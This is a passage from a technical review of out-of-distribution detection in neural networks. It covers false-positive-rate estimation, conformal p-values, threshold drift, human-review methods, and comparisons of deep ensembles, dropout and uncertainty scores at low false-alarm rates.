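MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so either set produces on average 100 false alarms at an FPR of 1% and 10 at 0.1%. For $n$ independent ID inputs and a true FPR of $f$, the standard error of the count is $\sqrt{nf(1-f)}$, which is about 10 false alarms at 1% and 3 at 0.1%. The measured FPR will therefore usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2% if the true FPR is 1%, but may fall anywhere from 0.04% to 0.17% if it is 0.1%.

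As a rule of thumb, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the reported TPR is unlikely to be accurate if the size of the test set times the desired FPR is below 100. A count of 100 has a standard error of about 10%. Only ID inputs can cause false alarms, so it is safer to apply the rule to the number of ID test inputs, which should then be at least 10,000 for an FPR of 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

Their own lowest targets break the rule. At a target of 0.001%, the harmless Sophos test files should produce about 28 false alarms, and the neural-network ensemble raised only 12 at its TPR of 80.2%. On EMBER2018, a target of 0.01% allows 10 false alarms. Small counts also make the combined score erratic. A detector that should raise 10 false alarms could easily raise 13 by chance, which would lower its score by 0.3.

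The realised FPR also depends on which inputs happen to be used to set the threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the realised FPR, a result it credits to earlier work. If the threshold is the $k$-th highest score among $n$ ID calibration inputs that played no part in training, the realised FPR follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution for any continuous score distribution. For example, if an engineer has 1,000 calibration inputs and flags anything that scores above the tenth-highest, the distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(10,\, 991)$.

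In the example, the realised FPR follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of thresholds set this way will have a realised FPR between 0.5% and 1.7%. About 46% will exceed the 1% target, and 7% will exceed 1.5%.

| Calibration inputs | Threshold for 1% | Standard deviation | Threshold for 0.1% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
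| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.31 points | highest score | 0.10 points |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest | 0.10 points | 10th-highest | 0.03 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000th-highest | 0.03 points | 100th-highest | 0.01 points |

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 0.1%, the standard deviation is as large as the target.

A large test set can't correct the error in a threshold set on a small calibration set. If the engineer checks the threshold set on 1,000 inputs against 10,000 test images, the number of false alarms still averages 100, but its standard deviation is 33 instead of 10. Nearly all of the extra variation comes from the calibration set.

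An engineer who wants to be 95% sure of staying below a 1% FPR has to pick a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, that threshold is the fifth-highest score, which gives an average FPR of only 0.5%. With 10,000, it is about the 84th-highest score, which gives an average of 0.84%. More calibration data lets the engineer use more of the permitted false alarms and catch more OOD inputs. The fixed 10% margin of Nguyen and colleagues does not depend on the amount of calibration data. It is ample for a validation set of millions, but with 10,000 calibration inputs and a 1% target it is only about one standard deviation of the FPR.

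### Conformal p-values

The same reasoning underlies conformal p-values, which convert any detector's score into a rank among calibration inputs. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of the calibration inputs, with higher scores for less familiar ones. The p-value of a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If six of 1,000 calibration inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is 7/1001, or about 0.007, and a detector with a 1% target flags it. If none score as high, the p-value is 1/1001, the smallest possible with 1,000 calibration inputs. A 1% target therefore requires at least 99 calibration inputs, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

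For a new ID input, the probability that $p(x) \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores, so it falls in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. Ties can only lower the false-positive rate. The bound holds for any network, provided that the engineer fixes the scoring function before calibration and that the calibration and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

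This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and the realised FPR it gives follows the Beta distribution above. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, for say 90% of calibration sets, they hold at every threshold at once. An operator can then choose the threshold after seeing the scores. The adjustment raises the p-values, so some detection is lost. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.005.

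Neither version guarantees that the detector will catch OOD inputs, because the calculation uses none. A detector that gives every input a random score satisfies the guarantee by flagging 1% of ID inputs, but it also flags only 1% of OOD inputs. Any claim about the TPR requires assumptions about the OOD inputs or tests on examples of them.

A limit on the FPR also differs from a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of choosing a cut-off for many p-values at once, controls this expected share. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends this work with upper bounds on the share of wrong flags that hold at many thresholds simultaneously.

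Such control requires many calibration inputs when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose that at most 10% of flags may be wrong in the earlier stream of 100,000 inputs, 100 of which are OOD. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the procedure needs about 1,000 inputs with the smallest possible p-value before it flags any. Even with a perfect detector, only about 200 inputs would have that p-value (the 100 OOD inputs and, by chance, around 100 ID inputs), so the procedure would flag nothing.

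*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal thresholds with ordinary validation thresholds for detecting phishing and spam, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target FPR of 1%. With scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4, switching from the validation threshold to the conformal one lowered the realised FPR from 4.0% to 0.8% and the TPR from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the switch lowered the FPR from 1.5% to 0.1%, but it also lowered the TPR from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low for deployment.

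Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, and a threshold must flag either all the emails that share a score or none of them. This coarseness probably explains the validation threshold's fourfold overshoot better than sampling error does, since the validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails. A fine-tuned BERT, an older and smaller language model, gave 1,176 different scores, and its two thresholds hardly differed (0.8% against 0.6%). An ensemble's MI is nearly continuous, so the choice between the two methods should matter less for it than the number of calibration inputs.

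### When ordinary inputs change

The guarantee fails if new ID inputs no longer resemble the calibration inputs. For example, the scores of ordinary inputs may rise when a camera is replaced or a hospital admits different patients. Bista and colleagues state the worst case in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between old and new ID inputs is $\varepsilon$, the realised FPR can be as high as $\alpha + \varepsilon$. A distance of 0.02 could therefore triple the FPR of a detector with a 1% target, but would raise the FPR of one with a 10% target to at most 12%.

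In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, measured the realised FPR in 96 settings with images, text and documents. For a target of 10%, thresholds set on ID training data gave an average FPR of 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out ID data from the test distribution gave 10.0%. Balachandran calls the difference drift, but some of it may come from reusing training data. The members of a deep ensemble have all fitted the training images, so they probably agree on them more than on new images from the same source. A threshold set on the training images would then be too low even without drift.

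Updating the detector on new, unlabeled inputs is risky. Some detectors store inputs they have classified as OOD and compare later inputs with them. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were soon ID, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

Balachandran proposes a safer way to reset the threshold from an unlabelled stream. The method kept the FPR at 4.2% on average, against a limit of 10%, and caught a median of 67% of the OOD inputs that an ideal threshold would have caught.

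He also proves that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose high scores become more common. Ordinary inputs may have changed, in which case the threshold should go up, or OOD inputs that resemble the strangest ordinary ones may have arrived, in which case it should stay where it is. The scores can look identical in both cases. A method that keeps the FPR within $\alpha$ in the first case can therefore catch no more than

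$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

of the OOD inputs in the second, where $\pi$ is their share of the stream. With 5% OOD inputs, this ceiling is 69% for the 10% limit that Balachandran tested. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 17%. This is a worst case, and the ceiling is higher when OOD inputs look clearly different from ordinary ones.

### Adjusting the threshold with reviewers' labels

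Reviewers can supply the missing labels because they examine every flagged input and find out which flags are false alarms. When OOD inputs are rare, nearly all inputs are ID, so the number of false alarms divided by the total number of inputs closely estimates the realised FPR. An operator can track this estimate with almost no extra work and raise the threshold when it drifts upwards. Misses are much harder to count because nobody reviews the inputs that the detector accepts.

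*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) treats ID as the positive class, so a false positive in that paper is a missed OOD input. Its 5% limit on false positives therefore limits misses but does not limit false alarms.

One method starts by sending every input to a reviewer. Once it has enough labels, it accepts the most familiar-looking inputs but still sends a random 20% of those for review. Each OOD input found in this sample counts five times, to represent the ones that nobody checked. The method then accepts as many inputs as it can while keeping an upper confidence bound on the miss rate below 5%. The bound holds for all thresholds and all times after an initial period, if the distributions don't change.

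More labels are needed when OOD inputs are rare. In simulations by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the method needed 1,770 labeled inputs before it could accept any when 20% of inputs were OOD, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both totals include about 354 OOD inputs, so at one OOD input per thousand, reviewers would have to label around 354,000 inputs first. The number of labels also grows roughly with the inverse square of the limit on misses, so lowering that limit from 5% to 1% would take about 25 times as many.

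The random checks then continue. In the stream of 100,000 inputs, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% accepts 98,911 inputs. Checking a fifth of these adds about 19,800 reviews and finds, on average, two of the ten missed OOD inputs. At one minute per review, these checks take 330 hours, compared with 18 hours for the flagged inputs.

Reversing the roles of ID and OOD inputs would give a method that limits false alarms instead. It would need many labelled ID inputs, which are easy to get.

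Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, keep the same reversed definition of FPR but also retrain the scoring function on the OOD inputs that reviewers find. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 20% OOD inputs in the stream, they kept misses below 5%. Starting from one common score, they reported an improvement of over 40% in the share of ID inputs accepted, and therefore fewer false alarms, compared with adjusting the threshold alone under the same limit on misses.

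When the OOD inputs suddenly became harder to recognise, the miss rate exceeded the limit until the system had collected enough new labels. At first it exceeded the limit by more with retraining than without, because retraining had fitted the score to the earlier OOD inputs. Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee for a version of the method that estimates the miss rate only from labels collected after the latest retraining. Their experiments used all the labels and a looser, hand-tuned bound, so the results support the practical method but do not show that the guarantee covers it. They leave covariate shifts, such as changes in noise or resolution, to future work.

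## How well do ensembles and dropout detect unfamiliar inputs at 1%?

Everett and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a 200-class portion of ImageNet. Each ensemble had five convolutional networks, trained for ten passes through the training images. They scored each image by the mutual information (MI) of 50 predictions, ten from each network with dropout on.

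Every ensemble had to detect Gaussian noise and natural images from another dataset. For the ImageNet ensemble, these images came from Adaptiope, a dataset built for research on transferring classifiers to new kinds of images. Everett and colleagues do not say whether Adaptiope shares any classes with their portion of ImageNet. If it does, some of its images count as OOD even though they belong to classes the classifier was trained on.

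The networks also differed between datasets. The MNIST network was small and custom-built. The Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks were 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18) adapted to small images, with extra dropout layers. The ImageNet ensemble used the standard ResNet-18 with a single dropout layer just before the output. All five of its members started from the same pretrained weights, whereas the members of the other ensembles started from different random weights.

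The table gives the standardised partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% for four baselines. Maximum softmax flags images whose highest class probability is low. The ordinary dropout ensemble is the design just described. The LAT dropout ensemble adds label adversarial training, which slightly alters half the training images to make them harder to classify. The deep ensemble makes one prediction per network, with dropout off. The last column gives the ordinary dropout ensemble's score converted to an average TPR.

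| ID data | OOD data | Maximum softmax | Deep ensemble | LAT dropout ensemble | Ordinary dropout ensemble | Average TPR, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 24% |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 50% |
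| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 50% |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 78% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope | 0.51 | not tested | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.62 | not tested | 0.77 | 0.67 | 34% |

### The dropout ensemble

The ordinary dropout ensemble beat maximum softmax on all ten dataset pairs, but its results ranged from almost useless to perfect. It caught nearly every handwritten digit when trained on clothing images, but only about a quarter of clothing images when trained on digits.

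At a 1% false-positive rate, the dropout ensemble scored at least 0.75 on six of the ten pairs. It was near-random on only two, MNIST against noise and ImageNet against Adaptiope, although the abstract describes earlier methods as near-random at this rate and says they fail to detect even Gaussian noise. The ensemble detected all the noise when trained on CIFAR-10, nearly all when trained on Fashion-MNIST, and 6% when trained on MNIST.

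The failure on noise therefore varies between experiments, but the experiments do not fully separate the effect of the training data from that of the network. Three datasets share an architecture, but their noise scores still range from 0.89 for SVHN to 1.00 for CIFAR-10, which suggests that the training data affects the score. The two much lower scores, for MNIST and ImageNet, come from the two ensembles with other architectures. Running the adapted ResNet-18 on MNIST would have shown how much of the failure came from the small network.

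The criticism also extends to MC dropout, but Everett and colleagues did not test dropout on a single network. Every dropout result in the table comes from five networks, so it is weak evidence of how one network would perform.

The table gives one figure per pair with no measure of spread, so a small gap, such as 0.62 against 0.65, may be due to chance. Everett and colleagues plotted five independent runs for MNIST and for ImageNet, and noted that the baselines varied more from run to run than their method did.

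### The deep ensemble was not a standard one

The deep ensemble did far worse than the dropout ensembles. On seven of the eight pairs tested, it scored between 0.50 and 0.58, which means an average TPR of at most 16%. On the eighth, Fashion-MNIST against noise, it scored 0.83. It beat maximum softmax on two pairs, tied on two and trailed on four, so Everett and colleagues overstate the gap between these two methods when they write that the deep ensemble significantly underperformed every other method.

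This ensemble is the LAT ensemble with dropout switched off at test time, and was not trained separately. Adversarial training was an optional step in the original 2017 deep-ensemble recipe, so the result still counts as a deep ensemble. Most engineers, though, would build one from five networks trained on unaltered images.

The deep ensemble and the LAT dropout ensemble use the same trained networks, so comparing their columns shows what test-time dropout adds. Most of the signal the dropout ensembles found was missing from the networks' predictions without dropout. Dropout raised the score on all eight pairs, for example from 0.53 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 against noise and from 0.58 to 0.99 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

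However, turning dropout on makes the predictions random and also increases their number from 5 to 50. With dropout off, a network gives the same answer every time, so repeating the pass adds nothing. A single dropout pass through each network would have kept the number at five and shown which change mattered.

Everett and colleagues suspect that the cause is the small number of networks. Five networks cover only five points in the space of possible weights, so they approximate the posterior crudely. A two-class example shows how this could hurt detection at a low FPR. If every network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, five networks can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and the MI is 0, 0.453 or 0.618. Suppose that slightly more than 1% of ordinary images produce a 4–1 split. To keep the FPR at 1%, the threshold then has to be above 0.453, and the detector misses every OOD image that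 produces a 4–1 split. Fifty dropout predictions allow more possible MI values, so the threshold can fall between ordinary and unfamiliar images that would score the same with five predictions.

Adversarial training could also have contributed, for example by making the networks agree more often. With dropout on, it had no consistent effect. The LAT ensemble scored higher than the ordinary one on five pairs, lower on four and the same on one, and the scores never differed by more than 0.10. These results don't show whether the same holds with dropout off, because the ordinary ensemble was run only with dropout on.

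The table is good evidence that these networks, with dropout off, detect unfamiliar inputs poorly at a 1% false-positive rate, but it is weak evidence about deep ensembles in general.

### What AUROC benchmarks show

Deep ensembles do well in another paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, which includes one of the same pairs, CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It uses five-member ensembles and a ResNet-18 from the same public code. With MI as the score, the deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.835 for MC dropout on a single network. The deep ensemble also had higher AUROCs on two other OOD sets, with 0.860 versus 0.829 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 other classes) and 0.856 versus 0.837 on Places365 (photographs of scenes).

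An AUROC of 0.872 looks hard to reconcile with the partial score of 0.50 that Everett and colleagues report for their deep ensemble. A simple model helps to judge the gap. Assume that the scores of ID and OOD images both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ the distance between the two means in standard deviations, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{TPR\ at\ 1\%} = \Phi(d - 2.326)$$

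If scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.872 gives $d \approx 1.61$ and a TPR of about 24% at an FPR of 1%. The average TPR over all FPRs up to 1% is about 16%, which gives a standardised partial AUC of 0.58. A detector with a decent AUROC can therefore have a standardised partial AUC not much above the one in the table. This model is only a rough guide because real MI scores cluster near zero and have a long upper tail, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

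Everett and colleagues' ROC curves for MNIST are a more direct example. The ordinary and LAT dropout ensembles detect noise well at FPRs above about 1%, but below that the TPR falls steeply to around 10%. About a hundred of the 10,000 test digits evidently had a higher MI than most of the noise images. These digits hardly affect AUROC, but they account for all the false positives allowed at an FPR of 1%. An operator who could accept an FPR of 2% would have found the same ensembles quite useful.

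Everett and colleagues also trained their networks for less time, stopping after ten epochs, whereas the networks behind the AUROC of 0.872 trained for 100. Undertrained networks tend to disagree about ordinary images too, which raises the scores that set the threshold. Everett and colleagues do not report their baseline networks' accuracy, so it is hard to say how much this mattered on CIFAR-10.

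The largest comparison is *probly*, which ran more than 20 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, three times each. Its deep ensembles had ten members, and its MC dropout made 100 passes through one network with half the units turned off. The table gives the mean AUROC for some of the methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
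| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble, MI | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The deep ensemble, scored by mutual information (MI), ranked fifth of 27 methods at detecting far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and sixth of 24 for ImageNet. MC dropout was no better than a single ordinary network on ImageNet and clearly worse on CIFAR-10.

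The ensemble could be among the best methods available and still miss most OOD images at a 1% false-positive rate. Under the normal model, its AUROC of 0.820 on far-OOD images for ImageNet corresponds to a TPR of about 15%, and its AUROC of 0.928 for CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 40%. The single network's TPRs would be 11% and 34%.

The rankings of dropout and deep ensembles also conflict less than they seem to. In the AUROC benchmarks, MC dropout used many passes through one network and did worse than an ensemble of several networks. Everett and colleagues compared an ensemble with dropout on at test time against the same ensemble with dropout off, and the ensemble did better with dropout on. Both results could be true if training separate networks and using dropout at test time each improve detection, which was the original argument for combining them. Neither AUROC benchmark tested a dropout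 ensemble.

### Is the ensemble worth its cost?

In *probly*, training an ImageNet ensemble took about 25 hours, compared with 3 hours for a single network. The ensemble raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820 on far-OOD images, but by only 0.006 on near-OOD images.

Two methods that need less computation did about as well as the deep ensemble on ImageNet. The Laplace approximation trains one network, fits a normal distribution around its weights, and draws many predictions from it. It matched the ensemble on both kinds of OOD image. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, which takes almost no computation. It did slightly better than the ensemble on near-OOD images and worse on far-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble did clearly better than both methods. A single network that measures the density of the training data in its feature space came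 close to the ensemble on near-OOD images, at 0.899, and beat it on far-OOD ones, at 0.935.

Ten networks are also a larger model than one, so part of the ensemble's lead may come from size and accuracy rather than from information in the networks' disagreement. A fair test of ensembling would compare the ensemble with a single larger network that uses the same amount of computation, but none of the results here include that comparison.

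One result suggests that the source of the disagreement matters. A "subensemble" trains ten versions of its last layer and shares all the others. On CIFAR-10 it classified about as well as other methods when allowed to abstain on uncertain images, but its AUROC was 0.502 for near-OOD images and 0.498 for far-OOD ones. The ten output layers all receive the same features, so if the shared layers represent an airplane as if it were a dog, none of the ten can detect the error. In a full ensemble, each network learns its own features. The ImageNet ensemble of Everett and colleagues falls between these cases, because its members fine-tuned the same pretrained features and its dropout acted only on the input to the last layer. This may have contributed to its low scores.

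### Mutual information or predictive entropy?

Everett and colleagues write that they chose MI because Smith and Gal had shown that it vastly outperforms predictive entropy at OOD detection. But Smith and Gal's table of AUC values is for detecting adversarial examples, which are ordinary images altered to make a classifier fail. Everett and colleagues did not themselves compare the two scores. Their maximum-softmax baseline is related to predictive entropy, but it was not computed from the same 50 predictions, so it can't show which score is better.

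The evidence for MI in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* does not settle the question either, because predictive entropy was not among the measures compared. MI outperformed two other measures of epistemic uncertainty. The first is the average squared distance between each prediction and the mean prediction. The second counts only disagreement about the top class. If five networks give "dog" probabilities between 0.55 and 0.99, they all choose dog and this measure is 0, while MI is positive. For the ensemble on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.872 for MI, 0.868 for squared distance and 0.776 for top-class disagreement.

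Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, compared mutual information with predictive entropy using Bayesian neural networks, which learn a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and draw new weights for each prediction. Raina drew 500 sets of weights and tested 5,000 in-distribution and 5,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) images for each pair of datasets. The table shows the share of OOD images missed at a false-positive rate of 5%.

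| ID data | OOD data | MI | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 28.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| MNIST | Omniglot (characters from 50 alphabets) | 18.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (letters in various fonts) | 24.8% | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 33.6% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
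| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 41.9% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 43.8% | 37.1% | 34.0% |

Predictive entropy missed fewer OOD images than mutual information (MI) on seven of the eight pairs. The difference was largest for Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, which should be easy cases. Raina observes that MI has a longer tail, which hurts it at extreme thresholds, and an FPR of 1% puts the threshold further out in that tail.

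MNIST and CIFAR-10 are fairly clean datasets, with few ambiguous images such as digits that could be either a 1 or a 7. This may be why these results seem to contradict the earlier argument that predictive entropy raises false alarms on ambiguous inputs. Raina points to DirtyMNIST, in which half of the digits are deliberately ambiguous, as a case where entropy separates ID from OOD images badly. The better score therefore depends on the ID data, and an operator can choose between them without any OOD examples by looking at the ID images with the highest scores. If most are ambiguous, MI is likely to do better. If the networks confidently disagree about them, MI also raises false alarms on them, and entropy may be safer.

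Raina's figures may not apply directly to ensembles. All 500 sets of weights come from around one trained solution. For CIFAR-10, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations in the last layer by 100 at test time to make predictions vary more. An adjustment that large could easily change the distribution of MI.

### Disagreement before the softmax

The softmax hides some disagreement between logits, which are a network's raw outputs for each class. If there are two classes and the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by 10, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.99995. If the gap is 20, the probability is practically 1. Two sets of weights could produce these two gaps for the same image, and the mutual information (MI) would still be near zero.

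Raina therefore measures disagreement between the logits. Let $z_1, \dots, z_M$ be the logits that $M$ sets of weights give to the predicted class, with any negative value replaced by a tiny positive one. One of the three proposed scores is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

$D$ equals $M$ when all the logits are equal and is close to 1 when one is far larger than the rest. For example, five logits of 10 give $D = 5$, while three logits of 10 and two of 2 give $D = 3.75$. A low $D$ is therefore a sign of an unfamiliar image.

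This score missed fewer OOD images than MI on all eight pairs, and fewer than predictive entropy on five, including all four with CIFAR-10. Two scores with nearly the same AUROC can still miss very different shares of OOD images at a given FPR. For CIFAR-100, MI and logit disagreement both had an AUROC of about 0.898, differing by at most 0.0003, but at an FPR of 5% MI missed 53.5% of the OOD images and logit disagreement missed 44.4%.

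Applying the score $D$ to a deep ensemble might need care. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so separately trained networks may end up with different average logits. $D$ would then show disagreement on every image, familiar or not. Raina tested only weights drawn from around one solution, which are less likely to have this problem.

### Disagreement inside the network

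Dropout also changes the outputs of the earlier layers. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which differs slightly from one dropout pass to the next. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, measure how far these embeddings spread. MC dropout already computes the embeddings, so measuring their spread takes little extra computation.

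The obvious measure, straight-line distance, can give the wrong answer. With a small network trained on MNIST for ten epochs, the embeddings of notMNIST letters were less spread out than those of ordinary digits. The reason is that embeddings of unfamiliar images tend to be shorter vectors. For vectors $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

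so distance grows with length as well as with angle. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° are 1 apart. Two of length 4 at only 30° are about 2.1 apart, although they point in more similar directions.

Nguyen and colleagues measure spread at each layer as the largest cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, between any two passes. This distance does not depend on vector length. With this change, the unfamiliar letters had the larger spread, as expected, after the same ten epochs of training. They report that adding these measurements to MI, predictive entropy and maximum softmax improved OOD detection for images, text and malware. The method gives one number per layer, so it still needs a rule for combining them into a single score.

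After longer training, to 100 epochs, the letters were mostly more spread out than the digits even when measured by straight-line distance, though the two overlapped a good deal. Accuracy on the digits hardly changed (98.82% against 98.85%), so accuracy alone does not show whether a network has trained long enough for its dropout spread to be a useful score.

### A different score for the same ensemble

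*probly* provides the cleanest evidence that the choice of score matters for deep ensembles, because it scored the same ten trained networks with both MI and a credal score. The credal score uses a set of possible predictions instead of an average. The set contains every prediction in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest values that any network gives for that class. The score is the largest entropy in the set minus the smallest.

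On CIFAR-10 this raised the ensemble's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 for near-OOD images and from 0.928 to 0.952 for far-OOD ones. On ImageNet the gains were 0.017 and 0.008, respectively. None of these gains required further training.

The credal score depends only on the most extreme predictions. Suppose nine networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and one predicts (0.01, 0.99). The credal score is 0.637, the same as when the networks split five against five, while the MI is 0.286, less than half its value for the even split. This sensitivity to a single network could explain why the credal score detects more unfamiliar images, but it could also be a drawback at an FPR of 1%. If one network in ten confidently disagrees with the others about more than 1% of ordinary images, those images alone use up the permitted false alarms.

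## Why do random noise and unfamiliar images pass as familiar?

A detector based on disagreement can miss an unfamiliar image if the networks agree about it, or if they disagree about it less than they do about the most disputed 1% of ordinary images. Researchers have several explanations for both cases. Only one of them, about extreme inputs, has been proved mathematically, and the proof does not cover ordinary images. The others rest on small experiments or remain conjectures.

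### Confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers, including ResNet-18, use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes its input on if it is positive and outputs 0 if it is negative. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the logits follow

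$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ is a matrix with one row per class and $a$ is a list of constants. Both differ from region to region.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for extreme inputs. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The probability of one class then approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

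1. The input moves along a straight line. A line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, and the number of regions is finite, so beyond some $\alpha$ the input stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is $\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$, where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are rows of $V$. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
3. The softmax converts an ever larger gap into a probability ever closer to 1.

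For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap in the final region is $0.4\alpha + 0.6$. The favoured class has probability 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.99 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.999997 at $\alpha = 30$. With temperature scaling, the probability still approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows, but more slowly.

The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. They also proved that radial basis function networks avoid the problem. Each unit in such a network responds less the farther an input lies from a training example, so all classes become about equally probable far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra output class also prevents arbitrarily high confidence. In ReLU networks with this design, the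 extra class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns a single network, so it does not show whether the members of an ensemble would choose the same class. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the analysis to several networks and to measures of uncertainty. It showed that when one input feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed, maximum softmax, the variance of the predictions, predictive entropy and MI all converge to fixed values. The result covers deep ensembles and also MC dropout, because each dropout pass uses a ReLU network with some units removed. It requires that the matrix $V$ in each network's final region contain no zeros.

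A fixed value can still be high. Suppose each of five networks ends up giving one class a probability of 1. MI is then 0 if the class is the same for all five, 0.500 if they split four to one between two classes, and 0.673 if they split three to two. The theorem therefore rules out an uncertainty score that keeps rising with distance, but not a high score. Ulmer and Cinà conclude in their abstract that such methods cannot reliably identify OOD inputs, which is more than they prove. They later accept that an ensemble with sufficiently diverse members could in theory succeed.

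Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the result with the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. A single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had wide, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had fewer. They attribute this to the greater diversity, but they measured the anchored ensemble's uncertainty by MI and the ordinary ensemble's by the variance of its predictions, so the choice of measure may also have contributed.

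These results matter most for data without natural limits, such as medical records. If someone enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit, it may be a thousand times too large, and the ensemble's members could still agree completely. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the theorem extends to networks with GELUs, a smoother alternative to ReLUs that many newer models use.

### Pixels have limits

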